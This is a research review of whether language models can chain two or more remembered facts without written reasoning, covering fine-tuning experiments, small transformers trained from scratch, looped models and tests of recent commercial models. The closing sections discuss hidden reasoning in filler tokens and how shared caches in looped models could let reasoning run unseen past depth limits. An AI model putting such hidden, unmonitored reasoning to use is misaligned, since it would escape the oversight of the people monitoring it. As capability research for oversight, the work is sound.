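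Shi's training method, which copies the state the model has after reading the entity's name, is the most successful way so far to get models to combine invented facts about real things. On the semi-synthetic benchmark, Llama's accuracy was 17% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with Shi's method, which improved accuracy on 17 of the 18 sets. If we subtract the 8% that Llama got right before training, ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 15% of the possible gain and Shi's method about 69%.

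Shi presents this as lifting the two-hop curse on the benchmark of Balesni and colleagues, who named the curse. But Balesni and colleagues reported partial success on that benchmark. Their models failed completely when both facts were invented, and Shi's method does not obviously extend to that case, because it needs a good existing representation to copy. A model with no prior information about Hay has no useful representation of that person, only one of the word "hay".

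*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original problem, because both facts in its questions were new to the model. It uses obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. In one example, the model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It is then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

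Six Qwen and Llama models memorised at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 8–18% of the biomedical two-hop questions and 5–8% of the academic ones. This is apparently better than the complete failure that Balesni and colleagues found.

The difference may be due to the entities, which are real even though the facts were new. A model may have read about IGFBP3 in other contexts. This design also makes it easier to guess correctly. In at least some of the experiments, each fact had its own training run, so a model asked to name a drug might answer "mecasermin" just because it had recently been trained to produce that word. A few correct answers of this kind would not show that the model had combined facts.

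Dai and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside the models. They copied the hidden state of the head entity from one layer to another in the same model, on the same question, and tried every pair of layers. With the best pair, accuracy rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its previous level. For Llama 3.1 8B on the biomedical questions, it rose from 18% to 46%. Copying added no new information, so the models must already have had it in layers where the second hop couldn't use it.

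These figures are upper limits, because finding the best pair of layers requires knowing the right answer. Some of the gain could come from trying many pairs, although the researchers report that other disturbances of the hidden state helped much less.

Dai and colleagues also followed the process during training. Once a model had memorised two facts, inserting a state from one layer into another began to produce the right answer. With more training, this worked for more pairs of layers, and in successful cases the model eventually answered without intervention. In the failed cases, the process stopped partway. They think this is because a model that already recalls both facts has almost no loss left, so further training changes it little.

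Their fix trains the head entity's state in a middle layer to resemble its state in a deeper one. It improved two-hop accuracy in all four models tested and nearly doubled it in Qwen2.5. The same method did much worse in Shi's tests. On the edited facts, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models, and afterwards Llama 3 8B answered only 7% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right. Shi's task differs because its questions end in a fact the model already knew, but a general fix should have worked on both tasks.

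### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

The main objection to all these experiments is that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, from text far more varied than the fine-tuning data. In the first version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues replied that their models could use the new facts in a chain of thought, so they had learned more than the wording of particular sentences. They also pointed out that the reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which suggests that models store the two in similar ways.

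Neither reply is conclusive. A model only has to state a fact to use it in a CoT, and Shi's experiments show that a model can state a fact without having it in a form the second hop can use. Fine-tuning through a company's service may also cause problems. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on the invented questions with CoT, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service taught it the new facts less effectively.

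Shi found that the same models combined newly edited facts much less often than their original ones, which is the most direct evidence for the objection. A test that uses only fine-tuned facts therefore tends to underestimate how well a model combines what it learned in pretraining. A model's failure with Russ and Hay doesn't show that it can't get from Dallas to Austin through Texas, because Texas appears in pretraining text in every role.

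However, pretraining does not guarantee the ability either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that latent two-hop reasoning about birth years barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, small models trained from scratch knew 97% of the single facts about certain people but could combine almost none of them. The curse is therefore not just a side effect of fine-tuning.

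Model size might matter, but the evidence is limited. Balesni and colleagues trained 2024 models on invented facts, and all of them failed, including GPT-4o, the strongest. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found large improvements in later models, but only on facts they already knew. Shi compared the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on newly taught facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smaller model's accuracy was 30% and the larger model's was 38%. With the models' original facts, accuracy was 54% and 61%, so the gap between new and original facts was almost the same in both models.

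## What in training decides whether two facts combine?

A fine-tuned model was first pretrained on a huge amount of text, and researchers usually can't tell which facts that text combines. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on only invented facts, so they know every question in the training data.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later studies follow. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer, similar to GPT-2, on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop questions built from only 95% of them. The model had to give the answer entity directly.

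After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training data right, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the held-out two-hop questions correctly. With further training on the same data, its accuracy on these questions kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call it grokking when a model generalises long after memorising its training data. On questions that combined two of the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

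Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. A model that memorises must store the 40,000 single facts and the answers to all 273,600 two-hop training questions. A model that combines facts stores at most 80,000 items: the single facts in its lower layers, and a second copy, in its upper layers, of each fact it uses as a second hop. The model learns to memorise faster, but training also penalises large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. When the researchers strengthened this penalty, grokking came sooner.

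This would also explain the failure on the other 5% of facts. They never served as a second hop in training, so nothing in training pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers. Results from a task that involved comparing two entities, for instance by age, support this explanation. There the model could look up both facts at the same time in the lower layers, and it eventually succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison.

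### Four ways to pair the facts

Each question in Wang and colleagues' hardest test combined two unpractised facts, so the test couldn't show which fact caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added questions that pair a practised fact with an unpractised one in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats this design with an eight-layer model and the same amounts of data as Wang and colleagues used, and examines the cause of the failure more closely.

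I-facts ("in-distribution") appear both individually and in two-hop training questions, while O-facts ("out-of-distribution") appear only individually. The real data consist of meaningless symbols, but four facts about people can illustrate the tests:

- I-facts: Ann's boss is Ben. Ben's doctor is Cara.
- O-facts: Dan's landlord is Ben. Ben's dentist is Eve.

| Test | Question | Correct answer | Accuracy after long training |
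|---|---|---|---|
| II | Who is Ann's boss's doctor? | Cara | about 100% |
| OI | Who is Dan's landlord's doctor? | Cara | over 80% |
| IO | Who is Ann's boss's dentist? | Eve | almost 0% |
| OO | Who is Dan's landlord's dentist? | Eve | almost 0% |

The model has learned all four facts but hasn't been trained on any of these questions. It succeeds when the second fact was used in two-hop training and fails when it wasn't, regardless of whether the first fact was. Training on questions that use Ben as the bridge entity to reach his doctor doesn't help the model find his dentist.

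When Ye and colleagues let certain facts appear in two-hop training questions only as the first hop, the model failed on held-out questions that needed those facts as the second hop. The more often a fact appeared as the second hop in training, the sooner the model learned to answer new questions with it.

Success on OI questions is less reliable than the table suggests. Ye and colleagues found that their model learned to answer them when 80% of the facts were I-facts, but not when 50% or 30% were. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used 95%. The effect of this proportion may explain why Johnston and colleagues found a stricter rule, that their small models needed practice with both facts in the right positions.

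### Where the second hop breaks down

On a question such as "Ann, boss, doctor", the logit lens showed the bridge entity, Ben, at the word "boss" by layer 5. The answer, Cara, began to emerge at "doctor" in later layers. The researchers used patching to test whether the model represents Ben the same way regardless of which fact leads to him. They replaced the layer-5 state at "boss" with the state from another fact that leads to Ben, such as "Dan, landlord". If the model still answered "Cara", the two states were interchangeable.

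Early in training, patches rarely worked. Patches from I-facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer II questions, and patches from O-facts did so later, as it learned OI questions. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state. The first hop therefore works for both kinds of fact once the model represents Ben consistently.

Decoding the bridge entity, such as "Ben", from a hidden state is a poor way to tell whether a model can combine two facts. Ye and colleagues could decode it from 92% of states produced by I-facts while their model was still only memorising and could not yet answer any new two-hop questions reliably.

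*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines what the upper layers do by predicting the model's final hidden state from its layer-5 state with a linear formula. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions. When the model recalls that Ben's dentist is Eve, the lower layers have apparently already found Eve, and the upper layers only convert Eve's representation into the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Ben's representation instead and still have to look up his dentist.

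Blocking attention gave more direct evidence than the linear fit, which doesn't prove that the upper layers can't look up facts. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity did great damage in the lower layers and little in layers 6–8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6–8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

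The best evidence that the upper layers lacked the second fact comes from an experiment that taught it to them. The researchers took the model's internal states for entities and relations, fed them into layer 6 in the combinations found in the O-facts, and trained layers 6–8 to give the right answers. In the example, this would teach the upper layers that Ben's dentist is Eve without showing the model a two-hop question about it. Accuracy on both IO and OO questions improved substantially.

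This explanation differs slightly from that of Balesni and colleagues, who suspect that the first hop leaves the bridge entity in a form the second hop can't use. In these small models, the bridge entity is usable, but the second fact isn't available in the layers where it is needed.

### Running the same layers twice

If the problem is that facts are in the wrong layers, a looped transformer should help. The researchers made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, so the input effectively went through the same block of layers twice. They also tested a Llama-style design and ordinary-language questions based on Wikidata.

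| Test | Ordinary model | Looped, artificial symbols | Looped, ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | about 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| OI | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| IO | almost 0% | 97% | 74–79% |
| OO | almost 0% | 84% | 62–66% |

The column for artificial symbols gives results for the GPT-style model. The Llama-style model did worse on those symbols, getting 83% of IO questions and 54% of OO questions right. The looped model did better with more layers, getting about 10% of OO questions right with four layers and, according to an appendix, about 60% with eight, so the 84% may come from a deeper version.

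Looping changes how the model represents the bridge entity, as well as the availability of facts. In the looped model, the state that represented the bridge entity, Ben, after the first hop closely resembled the state after layer 1 when the model read "Ben". Their cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with about zero in the ordinary model. Sharing weights makes the two states similar because the same layers have to process both.

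A looped model also does more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of distinct layers, so the improvement could come from greater depth alone. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a four-layer block that runs twice with an ordinary eight-layer model. The looped model learned to answer OO questions. The ordinary model could often find the bridge entity but never learned to answer the questions, however long it trained. Looped models still needed long training. When the block ran four times, the model memorised its data in about 100 passes through the training set but took thousands more to answer OO questions.

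*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which all the O-facts were about a separate set of 500 entities that never appeared in two-hop training. Its basic looped model got 71.1% of II questions right but only 8.3% of OO questions. The training also included only two practice questions for each I-fact, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' study and in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which could explain some of the difference.

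After the first pass, Fu and colleagues could read the correct bridge entity from the hidden state with near certainty, even on the OO questions. But that state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge entity's input embedding, the form the first layer normally receives. When they replaced roughly half of the state with the embedding, accuracy approached 100% on both tests without further training. Their improved architecture passes the embedding along with the hidden state on each loop, much as Zhang and Chen's models do.

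Shi found that the input embedding was a poor target in ordinary language models, but the two results are compatible. A second loop starts again at the first layer, which takes embeddings as input. In an ordinary model, the second hop starts several layers up, where the input is normally a representation of an entity that earlier layers have partly processed.

A change to the training data can have a similar effect. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples in which an entity maps to itself, as in "Ben is Ben". Models trained this way could combine facts they had never used in a two-hop question. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified setting, because without them the model never learns similar representations for the head and bridge entities. But giving Ann and Ben similar representations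 is closer to a shortcut than to two separate lookups, and according to the identity-bridge study, standard transformers tend to solve these tasks by shortcut.

### How much practice a model needs

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, how soon the model generalised depended on the number of two-hop training questions per single fact. At 7.2 questions per fact, it generalised only long after memorising. At 18, it answered 96.7% of held-out questions correctly before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio made no real difference.

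The ratio was only 0.5 in Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. By Wang and colleagues' count, the models would have had to store second copies of 450 facts to combine facts, but could instead have memorised the 450 answers, so combining would have saved no storage.

Models need much more training data to learn longer chains of facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 models on the facts of 500 invented people, with 20 relations each. The table shows the smallest training set that gave at least 80% accuracy on held-out questions.

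| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | about 200,000 | about 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | about 2 million | about 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grows about tenfold with each hop, though the number of possible questions grows twentyfold. The main reason for this growth seems to be the variety of relations. When Yao and colleagues used only one possible relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching the model shorter chains first also reduced the number needed, from 200,000 to 40,000 for three hops and from 2 million to 100,000 for four.

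The wording of two-hop text in pretraining also matters, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, which used biographies of 100,000 invented people in ordinary English. Some people appeared in two-hop text during pretraining and the others only in single facts. When the two-hop text always named the bridge entity, the model got 2% of direct two-hop questions right, even when they were about people in that text. Accuracy rose to 54% when the text left out the bridge entity, and to 76% with the best mixture of formats.

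No format helped with people who had appeared only in single facts. Even the 76% may include some recall, because the model had already read two-hop statements about the people in the test. The researchers conclude that the practice taught associations with particular people instead of a general method.

### Does the pattern hold in fine-tuned language models?

Newly taught facts resemble O-facts, because the model has learned them individually but never used them in a longer chain. Well-known facts from pretraining resemble I-facts, assuming that ordinary text has given the model enough practice in combining them. If so, the model should be able to combine a new first fact with a well-known second one, but not two new facts, which is roughly what Balesni and colleagues found.

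This match is an inference, since the experiments on small models included no facts from real pretraining. The effect sizes also fit poorly. The small model answered over 80% of OI questions correctly, but Shi found that fine-tuned models combined a new first fact with an old second one only about 30% of the time. Perhaps the fine-tuned models don't produce the bridge entity in a usable form from the new fact, which was not the obstacle in the small models.

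The clearest test of the analogy is a question that needs an old fact followed by a new one, which models should get wrong, as they do the IO questions. Shi's models usually answered such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, but Shi trained a separate set of weight changes for each edit, so a model could often succeed just by repeating the word it had recently been trained to output.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) ran a better test, because their model learned many new facts together and had to choose between the answers. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then asked which language is spoken in John Doe's city. To make the new fact the second step instead of the first, they taught the model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor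 of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They measured the correct answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 means it was always the model's top choice.

| Layers that could change during fine-tuning | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |
| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Only the last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the first 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model could use new facts in both positions, so the analogy with IO questions does not hold here. The second position was still harder, and an average rank of 1.80 means the model often ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. The results also depended on the learning rate, and the researchers focused on settings where the model combined facts most reliably.

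The rows for partial fine-tuning suggest a reason for the difference. When only the early or only the late layers were fine-tuned, the model could still recall the new facts individually. But it could use them as a first hop only if they were in the early layers, and as a second hop only if they were in the late ones. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently stored each fact in both places, whereas the small models seem to have stored O-facts only in their lower layers. This would also explain why AlphaEdit, which edits early layers, worked better for first hops in Shi's results.

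Feng and colleagues think models learn to use new facts this way during pretraining, when the training text contains a consequence of a fact they have already learned. To predict that John Doe's neighbours speak Japanese, a model can either memorise the sentence or learn to retrieve his city and infer the language from it. If so, the order of the training data should matter, because a model can't retrieve a fact it hasn't learned yet.

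In one experiment, researchers paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and made up two relations so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that saw the "dax" facts first, or mixed with their "wug" consequences, could later work out the consequences of new "dax" facts. Models that saw all the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same training sentences. They still improved slightly, which the researchers can't explain.

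In another experiment, they took the weight changes from learning the consequences after the facts and added them to a model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the correct animals for the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. With weight changes from training on the consequences alone, it improved only to 8.38. So the changes from learning the consequences after the facts contained a reusable way of getting from a stored city to its animal, as well as some memorised answers.

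Familiar facts also differ in how useful they are for further inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. It tested whether a model that had learned an invented link for one city, such as Paris and a crab, would extend it to another, such as Munich, which is not a standard two-hop question. Whether the underlying facts could be read from the model with a simple linear formula before fine-tuning predicted success better than how well the model recalled them, even after controlling for recall and for how often the subjects appeared in text. The analogy with I-facts may therefore fail even for some well-known facts.

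## How well do recent models answer harder two-hop and three-hop questions?

Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt tested how well large commercial models combine facts they learned in ordinary pretraining, which experiments on small or fine-tuned models can't show. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, he used "natural" facts, which the models already knew, but joined them in ways that almost no text would. Most of his questions link facts through a number. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon.

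### How the questions limit shortcuts

Greenblatt generated the questions from templates. Most chains begin with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to identify an element, a US state (by the order in which the states joined the Union) or the winner of an award, such as a Nobel Prize or an Oscar, in the year 1900 plus the number.

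Some chains continue from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the prizewinner to a year or day of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. The model has to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska, and from Nebraska to its flower.

Every template has many possible answers, and Greenblatt aimed for a model that always guessed the most common one to score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate steps, so assuming a typical age or a well-known state doesn't help much. He also left out phrases that work as names, such as "the 17th US president". A reply had to consist of the answer alone, so a model that wrote "86" before "radon" got no credit.

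He relied on the facts being unrelated to prevent memorised links, and did not run a document search like the one for SOCRATES. Some web pages must mention both Tesla and radon, but hardly anyone has a reason to connect them. The few chains that start from a year are less well protected. For example, one question asks for the day of the month on which the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1966 was born. A biography of the winner would probably give both the film's year and her birthday, so a model could have linked them directly.

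### The scores

Greenblatt ran the questions with and without filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Guessing alone could get up to 5% right, so GPT-4's three-hop score is no evidence that the model combined facts, and Opus 4's is hardly better. Gemini's scores are far too high to come from guessing. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

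These are raw scores, so some of the errors could come from missing facts. Greenblatt checked this with Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, so it must have answered fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, although it knew nearly all the facts. The check is weaker evidence about other models, especially older ones, which may not know who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in a given year.

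Oddly, Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor. Someone replying to the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and may be a smaller model. If so, a newer model can score better on other tests and still do worse on this one.

The choice of facts also affects scores considerably. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions ending in a state or an element, which he expected to involve more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, a larger gain than it got from filler. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the easier set left out. Gemini still scored higher than Opus 4, but its lead shrank from 29 points to 1. A single percentage from this test is therefore a poor measure of how often a model can combine two facts in general.

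The four-hop result is harder to explain than the three-hop one. A two-hop question requires the model to join one pair of facts, and a three-hop question requires two joins. If each join worked 60% of the time, Gemini should answer about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the three-hop questions correctly, and it got 34%. But by the same reasoning it should answer about 22% of the four-hop questions correctly, well above chance. This calculation is rough because longer chains use a different mix of templates, but it suggests that a fourth fact does more than add another chance of error. Perhaps the model runs out of layers before it can complete the chain.

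### Claude 3.5 Haiku does badly

Greenblatt also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's study of the Dallas question. It had a very low two-hop score, which he cites as a sign that guessing doesn't work on these questions, since Haiku is presumably a decent guesser. This suggests the score was probably not far from the 5% limit he had aimed for.

The model that gave "Austin" a probability of 98%, apparently by way of Texas, could rarely get from Tesla to radon, the element whose atomic number is his age at death, 86. One possible reason is the type of bridge entity, which also made a large difference on SOCRATES, the test built by Yang, Kassner and colleagues. Many documents mention Texas, but few give 86 as someone's age at death, and even fewer use that age to look up an element.

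Haiku is also a small model, and Greenblatt reports the single-fact check only for Opus 4.5. Some of Haiku's errors could therefore come from being unable to answer the single-fact questions, such as how old Tesla was or which element is number 86. To separate these explanations, a tester could ask Haiku for each fact on its own and then compare number chains with state chains, using only the facts it answered correctly.

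### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether models could do this by 2026. The easier task is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. The harder task is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

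Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. Gemini answered the harder one correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong.

Greenblatt also wrote many other questions of each kind. The table shows the results, with the question repeated five times for Opus 4.5 and filler added for Gemini.

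| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Both tasks require the model to recall two facts and add them, but the second also asks for the element with that atomic number. This extra step lowered Opus 4.5's score from 86% to 7%, even though the model can nearly always name an element when given its number. The second set of questions also leaves out facts about atomic numbers, but that small difference could hardly explain such a large drop.

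The difference makes sense if models struggle to do lookups one after another. A model can retrieve both numbers in the same layers, because neither depends on the other, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. With more facts, models were also better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain with the same number of steps, though Greenblatt had expected a larger difference. When Gemini added six facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which had a median of 288.

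In the first task, Opus 4.5 could not have added so many pairs correctly unless it could recall both numbers without writing them down. This also answers a possible objection to the check on single facts, that a model may be able to produce a fact only by working it out in writing.

### Was Gemini reasoning in secret?

Users cannot turn off Gemini's reasoning, so its scores depend on Greenblatt's workaround. He accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various companies' models, and estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

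His best evidence that Gemini wasn't doing hidden reasoning is that it failed the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of these right when it could reason, so Gemini should also have done well if it had been reasoning. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and found that raising the limit hardly changed the results.

The workaround could also have made the scores too low. Gemini had to continue a reply that Greenblatt had started, after reading 20 worked examples meant mainly to discourage reasoning. This is unusual for a model trained to reason before it answers.

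### Does filler still leave a single pass?

Filler raised Gemini's two-hop score by 14 points and nearly doubled its three-hop score. For the Claude models, repeating the question several times helped about as much. Scores rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more filler or more copies of the question, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

A reader of the post asked whether a model given 300 extra filler tokens still answers in a single pass. Greenblatt argued that it does, because the tester writes the filler and the model processes it along with the question. The model generates no text before the answer, so it can't write down an intermediate result.

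In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. Information from layer 20 at one token can reach only layers after 20 at later tokens, so the computation still ends at the last layer. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel. The same layers were enough once the model had filler, so some of the failures without it must have had a cause other than too few layers.

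Repeating the question may also help because a transformer reads from left to right, and the second relation can come before the first. In "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model reads "atomic number" before Tesla's name. By the time it reads "atomic number" in the second copy, it has already read the name in the first. Repeats can also substitute for worked examples. When the prompt contained no examples, they raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. Only tests inside a model can show what it computes at these extra positions.

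The scores without filler are more comparable to the Dallas question, because Haiku had to answer that prompt at the next token. Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more relevant to safety, since in practice a model usually has plenty of tokens it could use for hidden reasoning.

Filler can raise or lower a model's score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested filler on Astra, OpenAI's looped model, with no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 samples. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points from a baseline of 77%. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered its score by about 14 points. A tester who tries only one amount of filler could underestimate what a model can do.

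### When the prompt contains the facts

If models fail mainly because they can't retrieve the second fact in time, they should do much better when they can read both facts. Greenblatt tested this by giving Opus 4.5 a table for every hop. For a question about a physics prize, the table listed the winner for each possible year. When he repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

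The model can solve this version by matching strings, without knowing anything about physicists. The result therefore shows that Opus 4.5 can carry out several lookups in a row, which agrees with what Detkov and colleagues found for invented chains in the prompt. The difficulty in the ordinary questions seems to be recalling facts from memory in the middle of a chain.

Newer models can follow much longer chains of this kind. On n-hop lookup, a test with chains of up to ten hops that presumably also supplies its facts in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The test is therefore too easy to measure Astra's limit.

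Small models can fail two-hop questions even when they need no knowledge from pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu told models the birth years of three people, then told them which other people shared those years. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year, the model should complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

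Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens of text each. None beat guessing reliably. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens separated the statements. If we assume that a model either finds the right year or picks one of the three at random, a score of 50% means that it found the year only a quarter of the time:

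0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.50

Weak training is an unlikely explanation. On ten standard benchmarks, Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored an average of 2.5 points higher than a model Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget. But all 64 models were base models, with no training after pretraining, whereas Greenblatt tested finished products, as did Detkov and colleagues. Size and later training could both explain the difference, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill. He recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, so that a model's internal states develop for reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge.

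So recall may not be the only obstacle for a small base model, which may not have learned to follow two links at all.

### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

Greenblatt's scores are no longer the best available. Subramani later compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new prompts, running each at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and often far better.

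One series of prompts extends the same chain one step at a time. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of an inventor, and the shortest version asks the model to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The next replaces Belgrade with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third replaces the Danube with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the last replaces Ulm with Einstein's birth city.

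| Starting point of the chain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Even the shortest version has at least three steps: from the city to the inventor, from the surname to its length, and from that number to the element. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can answer questions with four or five hops, including a somewhat rare fact, while Sol's limit is two or three hops.

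Astra's fall from 62% to 20% in the table is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge, because Einstein's birth in Ulm is well known. A limit on the length of the chain would better explain it. The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to be meaningful with 50 runs each.

A model may be able to skip some steps. Few capitals have an international airport named after an inventor, so a model might identify the inventor from that clue alone, without working out the river or the city. But if Astra had relied entirely on that clue, the extra steps at the start should not have lowered its score so much. In another pair of prompts, the longer version describes Japan as the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra answered both versions correctly every time, perhaps because this description is so common that it works almost like a name and the extra hop adds little difficulty.

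Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. But these percentages mostly measure how reliably a model answers one particular question, whereas Greenblatt's measure how many different questions it can answer, so the scores can't be compared directly. Astra's score on Greenblatt's questions could be well above or below its average here.

Multi-hop questions also seem to be harder for Astra than other tasks it does without CoT. Researchers often measure ability without CoT as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) did this for maths problems, using Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take a typical competitor in a US maths contest. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra's horizon at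 between 8 minutes and an hour across a wide variety of tasks, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra's range is uncertain because it includes ten hypothetical sets of long tasks on which the researchers assumed that Astra would score zero. Without them, the estimate rises to 2.5 hours.

Yet Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra misses. A long time horizon on other tasks is thus a poor guide to how many facts a model can chain together.

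### Why Astra might be better

According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater general intelligence and says that, even with its loops, the longest chain of steps Astra can take without writing them out is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani replies that greater intelligence doesn't explain the improvement without a specific mechanism that lets a model retrieve more facts in sequence, and suspects that looping is that mechanism. Kohli and colleagues provide some support for this idea, since their small looped models combined facts that an ordinary model of the same depth could not.

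In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, written before the model's release, Raschka notes that running layers again adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have a similar effect. Astra and Sol differ in more than their loops, so comparing their scores can't show how much looping contributed. Measuring that would require two models with the same training, one with loops and one without.

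Looping could also change what filler tokens do. A transformer caches what it computes for each token, and attention reads this cache at later tokens. Normally each layer reads only the entries written at the same layer. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped designs that share the cache between passes, so an early pass at a new token can read results from a late pass at an earlier token. Each filler token could then continue a chain of reasoning from where the previous one stopped, without the reasoning appearing in the text. In such a model, limiting the number of loops per token would no longer limit how many facts the model could chain together over a long reply.

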